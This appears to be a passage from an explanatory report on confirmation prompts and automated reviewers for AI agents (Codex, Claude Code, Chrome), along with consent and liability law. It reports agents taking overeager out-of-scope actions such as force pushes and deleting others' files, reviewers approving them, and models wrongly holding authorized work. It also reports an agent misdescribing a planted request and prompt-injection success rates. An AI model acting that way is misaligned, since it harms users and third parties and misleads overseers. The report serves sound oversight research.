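In Yan's experiment, people who received fewer requests did not stop more of the unrequested actions. For one group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. This group stopped 53.9% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for people who decided on all 18 actions, a difference small enough to be chance. But 18 requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about a long day with a coding agent.

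Some requests can be removed with almost no loss of safety. Zhong and colleagues report that YoloFS, the file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, needed less input from users on 112 routine tasks, and agents completed as many of them as before (99%). For reversible actions outside the file system, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and an option to undo the action later.

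Holding changes back means the user has to review them at the end, which creates other problems. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents produce. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a study in which 12 employees of a technology company checked finished runs of Magentic-UI. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, a clearer display of the agent's steps helped people find errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong.

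The fuller previews in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues also made judging requests more mentally demanding. The average score on a standard mental workload questionnaire rose from 27.3 with the short description to 43.0 with the fullest preview. Each participant judged only 12 requests, so the experiment can't show whether people would keep reading such previews all day.

Plan review relies on developers' ability to notice when an agent is heading in the wrong direction. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) lists planning with the agent as one of four kinds of oversight work, along with setting limits in advance, monitoring the run and reviewing the result. When Wu and colleagues asked why developers interrupt agents, 65% chose a misunderstood task or a wrong direction, and 54% chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% chose a risky or destructive command.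 A plan shows the direction and the approach, so people can catch the mistakes they already tend to notice. It doesn't show a command that will delete the wrong folder two hours later. No one has measured how many dangerous plans people stop.

A short delay before the "Allow" button works can interrupt an automatic click. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reviews earlier research in which well-framed delays helped people tell good AI advice from bad and made them rely on it less. Research on brief pauses in conversations with AI found that people skimmed when there was too little friction and were burdened without benefit when there was too much. A three-second wait barely slows a bank transfer, but before each of 200 commands it adds ten minutes in total, and many users would spend the wait looking at something else.

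Amazon's design guide recommends typed confirmation for irreversible deletions. It should work best if the text differs each time, such as the name of the folder. People can learn to type "confirm" as automatically as they click a button, but to type `family-photos` they have to look at what the agent is about to delete. This is a reasonable inference from how habits form, but it needs to be tested with agents.

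**Varied layout.** In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested several ways to draw people's eyes to the most important part of a security dialog. Some were purely visual, and others briefly blocked the risky choice. An agent's harness could use similar methods to draw attention to the destination of a payment. It makes more sense to give payments and permanent deletions a layout that routine requests never use than to change every request at random. Random changes would probably annoy people, and they would get used to those too. The harness must then recognize payments and permanent deletions reliably, because a dangerous request in the routine layout would look safer than before.

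None of these remedies protects a user who faces the same bad request repeatedly. A person who blocks 90% of bad requests, a far higher rate than anyone achieved in these tests, would still approve at least one of ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. *Approve What, Exactly?* discusses limits on how often an agent can ask, a rule that only one request can be open at a time, and a lockout after several refusals. These measures give an attacker fewer attempts, but whether each remaining attempt succeeds still depends on whether the user reads the request.

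## Letting a second model answer most requests

People who have just answered 50 routine requests approve nearly every dangerous one, so a designer may ask them far less often. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both did this for their coding agents by having an automatic reviewer answer many of the requests that used to go to the user.

### Following one deletion

Suppose a user asks Codex to free some disk space, and the agent proposes deleting a folder called `thumbnails`. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the current documentation for Codex's reviewer, describes what happens next.

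If the folder is inside the workspace, the area that Codex may change freely, the deletion runs at once and nobody reviews it. If the folder is in the user's photo library, Codex has to request permission to leave its sandbox. With Auto-review on, the harness sends this request to a second agent, together with a shortened transcript that includes the user's messages and the results of earlier steps. The reviewer can also look things up, as long as it changes nothing. The request can then end in one of three ways:

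- **Approved.** The user had written "delete the `thumbnails` folder in my photo library", and the command deletes only that.
- **Blocked with a reason.** The user had written only "free up some space", and the folder turns out to contain original photos. Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. It may find something safer, such as clearing old downloads from the workspace.
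- **Passed to the user.** Codex finds no safer alternative, so it stops and asks.

OpenAI calls letting a second model answer requests "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes who answers but leaves the workspace the same size. The reviewer therefore does not protect against a badly chosen workspace boundary. If the only copy of a photo album is in the workspace, Codex can delete it without review.

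Three denials in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer checks again and may still deny.

### What OpenAI reported in April 2026

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
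| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex asked the user | 3 |

Three of the 720 actions outside the sandbox interrupted someone, which fits OpenAI's statement that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often. The ratio depends on the task and on how much the sandbox allows.

In OpenAI's test, the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests from March 2026 that users had approved. The figure therefore measures how rarely the reviewer blocks requests that users accept. It is weak evidence of safety, because users who approve out of habit also approve bad requests, and a reviewer that approved those too would get a perfect score.

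OpenAI tested the reviewer's safety on synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user wanted, for example by weakening a security setting. It denied 99.3% of the prompt injection cases involving stolen secrets, uploads to outsiders or an attacker's code. The figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI added the other categories, such as destructive deletions, though the company considered most of the additional actions it missed too minor to block.

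About one in ten of the overeager test actions therefore got through, and in real use the user would not have been asked about them. The user sees only the three requests that the reviewer did not approve, so they cannot correct its wrong approvals before those actions run.

### How Anthropic's auto mode decides

Anthropic launched its version for Claude Code on March 24, 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). The harness first applies the user's rules, then allows most read-only actions and most edits in the working folder. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

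The classifier works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check flags anything suspicious, and a slower check then reasons about the flagged actions only. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But on a separate set of 52 real overeager actions, adding the second stage raised the share allowed through from 6.6% to 17%.

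Unlike OpenAI's reviewer, this classifier doesn't receive the results of earlier steps. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to approve an action. But it can't assess some actions without those results. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes cancelling job 4417, the classifier can't determine whose job that is.

When the classifier blocks an action, the user can sometimes lift the block by naming the action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. The classifier should never approve sending private data to outsiders, whatever the user writes. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

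Auto mode also suspends broad standing permissions such as the "python" rule, since they would let commands skip the review. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, is less strict. According to *Get started with Claude Cowork*, a tool the user has set to "Always allow" runs in auto mode without the automated check, unless its supplier has marked it as destructive. A user who chose "Always allow" for an email tool just to stop the confirmation prompts may therefore have turned off the automated check for that tool too.

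### Why 89% and 83% are not comparable

In the study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the planted dangerous commands, or 89%. Anthropic's earlier engineering article reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 overeager actions, so it caught 83%. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show progress from 83% to 89%.

The August study used clearly dangerous commands that were planted and had no connection to the user's request, which made them easier to reject. The 52 actions came from real sessions in which Claude went too far while working on an employee's request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push.

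Anthropic also strengthened the classifier between the two tests. The smaller test covered only 52 actions, so its 17% miss rate is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Still, it is closer to what an ordinary user should worry about, because well-meant overreach is probably more common than an obviously destructive command.

In the August study, auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. A person who clicks through requests therefore adds almost nothing to auto mode's ability to spot danger. However, a person can add information that auto mode lacks, such as which photos matter or what a friend expects to hear.

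Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the study because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes work, so the manual sessions may have been riskier from the start.

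In a prompt injection evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the reviewer, so nearly all of the resistance comes from the models themselves. The difference was larger for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where 19.03% of attempts succeeded under full access and 5.83% under Auto-review. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole improvement. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

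### Requests that leave the limits unstated

An independent test produced much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks with incomplete instructions. In one task, the user asked for old experiment files to be deleted but didn't say whose. The correct answer allowed deleting only the user's own files, but an agent proposed deleting a colleague's, and its reviewer approved.

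| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | After the request stated the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% |

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so no reviewer could have known them. Using a stronger model didn't reliably help. Adding one sentence about the permitted files, owner and project did reliably help, and it also reduced needless blocks to 2% or 3%. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence in the request, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action.

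The benchmark contains deliberately ambiguous tasks, so these approval rates don't apply to ordinary work. Yang and colleagues also used the answer key to write the added sentences, and a hurried user would leave something out. The practical advice is still good, because typing "Delete my old test files, nobody else's" takes a few seconds and protects the user better than a more capable reviewer does.

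Even when the limits are stated, the reviewer can approve actions outside them. In one run with the added sentences, Codex's reviewer rated 30 of the out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, mostly because the damage seemed small or reversible. That reasoning is questionable when the files belong to someone else.

Models also make the opposite mistake, holding an action that is clearly authorized because it looks alarming. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested 30 model configurations on 106 workplace decisions. The models wrongly held 28.1% of the authorized actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of the unsafe ones. In one case, 24 of the 30 configurations held a single debt notice that an agent was about to send, even though signed checks confirmed the legal basis, the recipient's eligibility and a fair process.

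These were general models with a test prompt, not the reviewers in Codex or Claude Code, so the contrast with the 54% to 93% is only suggestive. The reason may be that models detect risk from the text they receive, so they react to the words "debt notice" even after someone has resolved the risk, and miss a limit that the user never wrote down. If every needless hold became a question for the user, approval fatigue would soon return.

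### Chrome's reviewing model

Google uses a reviewer in Chrome mainly as an extra filter. In December 2025, Parker described a model called the User Alignment Critic, which doesn't see the page and checks whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal. If a user is shopping for a T-shirt, the critic should allow the agent to add one to the cart but not to open the user's email settings.

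When the critic vetoes an action, the planning model receives feedback so that it can try something else. After repeated failures, the agent can return control to the user. A variant of the critic also decides whether a new website is relevant enough to the task for the agent to visit.

Chrome's usual confirmations still apply, so the critic's approval doesn't replace the user's. This is more cautious than auto mode but interrupts the user more often. The extra caution suits a browser, where mistakes often involve money or other people and a user can't restore an earlier version the way a programmer can.

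### A default that users may not have chosen

Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that auto mode became the starting mode in Claude Code for individual and team subscriptions on August 14, 2026. By November 12, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic began extending auto mode to most of its other apps in late October, though Enterprise customers generally still start in manual mode in those apps.

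Claude Code shows a notice the first time a session starts in this mode, and users who had already set another mode keep that setting. A person who dismisses the notice has still handed over most approvals without making much of a decision. OpenAI leaves more of the choice to the user. It recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks in its desktop app, and the user must enable Auto-review in the settings before it appears in the menu.

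Anthropic's default is probably better for people who would otherwise approve everything or turn the requests off, but it's worse for people who read them. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve each action by hand. A short question at first launch, with both options described fairly, would serve both groups.

With a reviewer, the user also gets fewer requests. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Users may pay more attention to rarer requests, but someone who has been away for three hours has to work out what the agent was doing before the question makes sense. The preview therefore needs more background than it did when the user was following along.

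Users also learn less about what the agent did on their behalf. Codex and Claude Code both keep a list of recent denials, which is useful for correcting the reviewer. But the approved actions are the ones that changed something, and users have to search the session's full record to find them. A short report at the end would help, such as "Approved for you: 14 downloads, 2 changes outside the project folder, 1 upload to the team's drive."

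Both companies warn against relying too heavily on the reviewer. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", and that testers at OpenAI found cases where it wrongly approved commands.

### Which requests should still reach a person

A reviewer model is well suited to questions it can answer from the user's request and a written policy. A person should answer when only they know the missing information, or when a mistake would be too serious to leave the decision to the reviewer.

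| Request | Who should answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Download a package that the project already lists | Reviewer | The project's files settle it |
| Delete a temporary file the agent made | Reviewer | Little to lose |
| Cancel "my job" when three jobs match | User | Only the user knows which one |
| Choose a photo for a birthday card | User | A matter of taste |
| Accept a dinner invitation | User | Someone else will rely on it |
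| Delete the only copy of an album | User | Nobody can undo it |

Given what Yang and colleagues found, an agent has the strongest reason to ask when the user's intent is unclear. The best question is often about the task rather than a single action. "Whose files may I delete?" sets a limit for the rest of the task, whereas the agent would have to repeat "May I delete these 40 files?" for the next 40. In auto mode, Anthropic encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. That makes sense when Claude is choosing between two equivalent tools, but not when it is about to delete something that may belong to someone else.

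A reviewer that searches for danger will let matters of taste through. An apology to a friend can have the right recipient, disclose nothing private and still sound cold. For such choices, the agent can offer a draft or a pair of options at a convenient moment and continue with other work until the user answers, so it doesn't need a confirmation gate for every one.

Some heavy users of auto mode choose not to let it approve messages to other people. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses it for all coding work but switches to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and checks each comment before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health configured it not to approve emails or Slack messages. Vorwerck interviewed them for Anthropic's own blog, so they are not a random sample, but their choice makes sense because the recipient will assume that the message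 came from the person whose name is on it.

A user who wants the agent always to ask before a certain action should set that as a rule in the harness. Claude Code's reviewer follows an instruction such as "don't push until I've looked", but it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation at every check, so the instruction can be lost when the harness shortens a long session. This is how Summer Yue's instruction was lost. A rule in the settings stays in place, and in Cowork a user can get a similar effect by setting an email tool to "Always ask".

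Anthropic advises users to watch closely when the work involves money, messages sent in their name or important files, and Cowork requires permission before it permanently deletes any file. But the testers' results suggest that a person alone is a weak safeguard against a destructive command. The automatic reviewer should check irreversible actions first, and the user should then decide on the ones that pass. In Cowork, however, the user's answer replaces the automated check for tools set to "Always ask". A user who chooses that setting to be careful with email therefore loses a check that might have caught a confidential attachment.

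## When an approval counts as consent, and who answers for the action

When an automatic reviewer approves a deletion, the user hasn't agreed to that deletion and may never have chosen the reviewer. If the folder held the only copy of a photo album, someone still has to answer for the loss. Whether the user consented doesn't settle who that is, because users can be responsible for actions they didn't agree to, and a company can still be responsible when the user did agree.

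Consent makes it acceptable to do what would otherwise be wrong, such as spending another person's money. Medical ethics and data-protection law both set conditions for consent, and four matter most for AI agents. The person must understand what they are agreeing to, agree to something specific, be free to refuse, and be able to change their mind.

### Three approvals tested

Suppose a user approves a restaurant booking after seeing the date, the restaurant and the phone number that the agent will share. In March, the same user gave the agent a site grant for a webmail account, and in December the agent uses that grant to forward a conversation to a new client. The user also has Claude in Chrome and has never changed its default mode, "Automatically approve".

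| Condition | Booking with a full preview | Site grant from March | Default automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Yes, if the user reads it | About the site, not about this email | Only if the user knows the mode exists |
| Specific | Yes | No | No |
| Voluntary | Yes, if declining is easy | Probably | The user never made a choice |
| Revocable | Until the cancellation deadline | For later emails, if the user remembers the grant | For later actions |

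Approving the booking counts as ordinary consent, provided the user read the preview. The site grant is harder to assess. The user did give the agent a permission in March, but the conversation that the agent forwarded didn't exist yet.

Consent to a broad grant of power can be valid. A power of attorney, for example, lets a relative or a lawyer make decisions that nobody can foresee. But the person who accepts it owes the signer legal duties, such as loyalty, and the signer can sue if that person breaches them. A model can't owe anyone a duty, so unless the company behind the agent accepts similar duties, a user who grants the agent broad power gives up control and gets little in return.

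The default mode is the weakest of the three as consent. An unchanged setting looks the same whether the user is happy with it or has never noticed it. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a cookie box the website had ticked in advance did not count as consent. That ruling concerns data, not the delegation of tasks, but the same reasoning applies. An automatic default may protect users better than requests they don't read, but that doesn't show that they agreed to it.

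### A real click and an empty consent

Most testers in Anthropic's coding study approved the planted dangerous command. A log would record each click as an approval, but few of those testers can have considered the command and decided that it should run. A click expresses consent only if the person has made some decision about the action, and someone who clicks by habit to dismiss the prompt has not made one.

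Consent can also fail when the user is paying attention. When Operator asked about the planted survey, it described the survey as the user's own request, so a "yes" would have been based on a false description. And a user can authorize far more than they know. Wang and colleagues give the example of "read the file and follow its instructions", which is explicit but hands control to whoever wrote the file.

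Contract law is less forgiving, since people are generally bound by what they sign even if they haven't read it. This is fair to the other party, who relies on the signature and can't see what the signer was thinking. A restaurant relies on a booking in the same way. The company that makes the agent, by contrast, designs the request, decides how often it appears and can measure whether people read it. If it has published evidence that most people approve a dangerous command, it can't reasonably treat the same kind of click as careful agreement.

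### Who answers for the agent's actions

The main objection to confirmation gates is that they can shift blame for the maker's failure onto the user. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the general pattern a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology, even if that person had little control over what happened.

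Anthropic tells people who use Claude in Chrome that they "remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude". The company lists messages, published content, purchases, any data Claude reads or changes, and compliance with other websites' terms. The clause has no exception for automatic mode, in which the user may not have seen the action. Anthropic's permissions guide prohibits Claude from making purchases, but if that prohibition fails, the user is responsible under the clause for a purchase the company had told them wouldn't happen.

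The best reply is that only the user knows what they wanted. Wang and colleagues call people the "only available ground-truth oracle" for their own intentions, and cite research on programming tasks where letting agents ask questions improved success by up to 74%. If the user means Anna Moreau but approves a preview that shows Anna Keller's full address, it seems fair for the user to apologize to both of them.

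But this is a reason to ask the user, and it supports holding them responsible only for what they could have answered. A user knows which Anna they meant. They don't know whether `python3 setup.py` will upload their files, or whether a web page has misled the model. A sensible rule assigns each failure to whoever could have prevented it most easily:

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
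|---|---|
| The preview showed the wrong date clearly, and the user approved it | The user |
| The preview showed only "Send email?" | The designer of the gate |
| The harness sent a different email from the approved one | The developer of the harness |
| Hidden text on a page caused a transfer without a request | The attacker, then the agent's maker |
| An employer switched off confirmations for its staff | The employer |

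A company's terms can't fully settle who answers for an agent's action, because an attacker's victim never signed them and consumer law limits what they can exclude. The EU's new product liability directive covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. If a defective product destroys data that someone keeps for private purposes, the manufacturer may owe compensation, and no contract can exclude that liability. A lost photo album could qualify, but the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a deposit for the wrong evening. A court can also reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so companies will probably point to the user's approval, and the quality of the preview would then matter a great deal.

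### People who never see the request

A user can consent only for themselves. If an agent emails the guest list to the wrong Anna, the guests lose some privacy without having been asked.

An agent can expose private information before it sends any message. Claude in Chrome takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and Anthropic warns that these can include private information "belonging to you or others". In automatic mode, the safety check can also receive the latest screenshot, and Anthropic may keep a copy in its record of the check. Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension on sites that contain other people's personal information. Taken literally, this advice rules out email, shared calendars and most social networks, so few users will follow it.

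Firm limits protect patients better than asking a hurried receptionist to read each preview. In organizations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, the extension is off by default. After an owner turns it on, it still can't open any site until the owner permits specific ones or changes the default. Anthropic still recommends against using it on pages with regulated data, and its contract for handling health data doesn't cover the extension.

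Software often lets one person change shared files when several people should decide. A storage service may allow either parent to delete the family album. If one parent approves the deletion, the agent has permission from the service and approval from that parent, but not the other parent's agreement. The harness could check who else uses the album, show this in the preview ("Two other people use this album") and move the files to the trash instead of deleting them.

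*Agents on a LEASH* (Michelson, Bibal and Minton, 2026) gives a tested example of protecting third parties in academic publishing. The researchers built an agent that checks new submissions to the *Journal of AI Research* and writes its assessment and reasons in a spreadsheet. A person then decides whether to reject the paper. In several cases the agent faulted authors for weak answers to the journal's questions, although its instructions were to check only that the answers existed. The written reasons exposed this error, which a bare request to approve a rejection would have hidden. When the researchers tried Comet, a commercial browser agent, they used a copy of the journal's site so that a stray click couldn't reject anyone's paper.

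### Users for whom the gate works badly

A confirmation step can make a website more accessible. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the international standard for accessible websites, require pages that create legal commitments or payments to let the user reverse the submission, have it checked for errors, or review and confirm it. This helps people who easily press the wrong key.

The same gate can be useless to blind users if its designer thought only of people who can see it. A screen reader speaks the text on a page, so it can't read a preview that consists only of a screenshot. It may not announce a request that appears silently in a corner, and its user can't tell which lines a diff deletes if they are marked only in red. Hand-offs can also fail if the agent's browser runs on a remote computer and reaches the user as video, because the screen reader has no text to speak.

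Time limits add to the problem. A 150-word preview takes 45 seconds to hear at 200 words a minute, though experienced users often listen much faster. Under the guidelines, users must be able to turn off, adjust or extend most time limits, so a short countdown before an action runs would need to offer the same options.

With children, the person who clicks may not be the person who gave permission. In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million to settle a US case about purchases inside children's apps. According to the Federal Trade Commission, Apple hadn't told parents that typing a password for one purchase also allowed unlimited further purchases for 15 minutes. A child using a parent's browser could take advantage of a standing permission in the same way, but a site grant may last for months. Requiring the parent's fingerprint for a payment would prevent this more reliably than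 an "Allow" button.

Pressure undermines consent even when the preview is perfect. An employee who has to clear 300 invoices by five o'clock can in theory decline any of them, but each refusal makes it harder to finish on time. For a similar reason, European data-protection authorities doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer's use of their data. An employer that sets the pace should be responsible for the resulting errors, even if an employee approved the action. A confirmation gate also can't detect a scammer pressuring the user by phone, though the law may later let the victim cancel what they agreed to under duress.

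### Order buttons and mistaken orders

Article 8 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires a trader who takes orders through a button to label it "order with obligation to pay" or use equally clear words. If the trader doesn't, the consumer isn't bound by the order. In a 2022 case about a hotel booking, the Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, so the trader can't rely on the rest of the booking page to make the obligation clear.

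The rule is written for a consumer who sees the button. If an agent clicks a correctly labeled button, the trader has probably met its duty, but the user may never learn that the click cost money. If the button is labeled "Continue", the user presumably isn't bound, even if the model inferred that the click would charge the card. The directive doesn't mention agents, so these are interpretations, not settled law. The agent's own confirmation prompt can restore the warning by labeling its button "Pay €60" instead of "Allow". When the user completes a purchase inside the agent's chat window, the prompt's button may be the order button, in which case the labeling rule should apply to it directly.

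The US addressed automated contracts earlier, in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted. Section 10 protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's automated system. A shopper who types "11" instead of "1", for example, can cancel the order if the website gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. To do so, they must promptly report the mistake, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them.

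The section is hard to apply when the user's own agent types the "11". It covers an error "made by the individual", and the shop can object that the individual made none. The shop may also have displayed a review page, which the agent clicked through. Section 14 further weakens the user's position, because it lets two automated systems form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The user could answer that the agent is only a tool, so its typing error is the user's own. If that fails, they have to rely on the general law of mistake. A gate that shows the user the quantity would avoid this dispute and give them their best chance to correct the error.

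Neither rule ties the approval to an exact amount and payee, as dynamic linking does for European bank payments.

### Consent to the use of personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it through a statement or a clear action. The company must be able to prove that the person consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. A site permission that takes one click to grant and a search through the settings to revoke would fail that last requirement if a company relied on it as consent to process data.

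Companies don't always need consent. For example, they can use data that is necessary to carry out a contract, so a restaurant may store a guest's phone number for a booking without asking for consent. The regulation also exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes, so someone who emails a guest list to a friend is unlikely to break the regulation. The exemption doesn't cover the company whose agent processes the list.

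If a user has told an agent to reject all optional cookies, the agent's click on a cookie banner expresses the user's wishes. If the agent instead picks "Accept all" because that closes the banner fastest, the website records consent that nobody gave, and the site's operator cannot distinguish it from real consent. Agents should choose the most private option unless the user has said otherwise.

### When the website objects

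A user can give an agent informed, specific and voluntary permission to do something that a website forbids. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, tests whether that permission is enough. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon accused Perplexity of using AI agents to "covertly intrude" into its store (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Perplexity had declined to label Comet's traffic in a way that would let Amazon recognize and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

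Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It had a strong precedent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the appeals court with jurisdiction over the case held in 2016 that Facebook could shut out another company's service even though users had willingly shared their passwords with it. In March 2026 the district court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of Amazon accounts. According to FindLaw, the court reasoned that the agent entered the accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. The appeals court put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

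On August 4 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out the order. The decision depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes in detail. Comet runs on the user's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without authorization. The court considered the assistant a tool and the person its user, so in its view Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray report that the judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could "expose users themselves to criminal liability".

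The court decided who enters Amazon's site, but not whether a user's permission overrides the site's objection. Amazon can still restrict access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. Such claims can be expensive. The data company hiQ won an important ruling under the same hacking law, but its dispute with LinkedIn ended in a $500,000 judgment against it after a court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

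The result might also be different for an agent in a cloud browser, where a remote computer contacts the shop. The maker's legal position could depend on where the browser runs, even if the user types the same request and approves the same preview. That makes little sense to the user, but it follows from a law about entering computers.

On September 10, the appeals court denied Amazon's request for a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling therefore stands and Comet's agent may keep shopping on Amazon for now, but the lawsuit has gone back to the district court.

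The ruling may expose users to Amazon's claims if they are the ones who access the site, a possibility that the law professor Eric Goldman raises in comments on McCarthy's post. Goldman sees a problem whether or not sites can ban agents in their terms. If they can, people may break rules they have never read, but if they can't, site owners lose a way to fend off hostile traffic. A lawsuit against an ordinary shopper seems unlikely, and a closed account is a more realistic danger. Anthropic's terms already make users responsible for obeying other sites' limits on automated access, which few people will look up before asking an agent to buy something. An agent that knows a shop forbids such access should tell the user before it signs in to their account.
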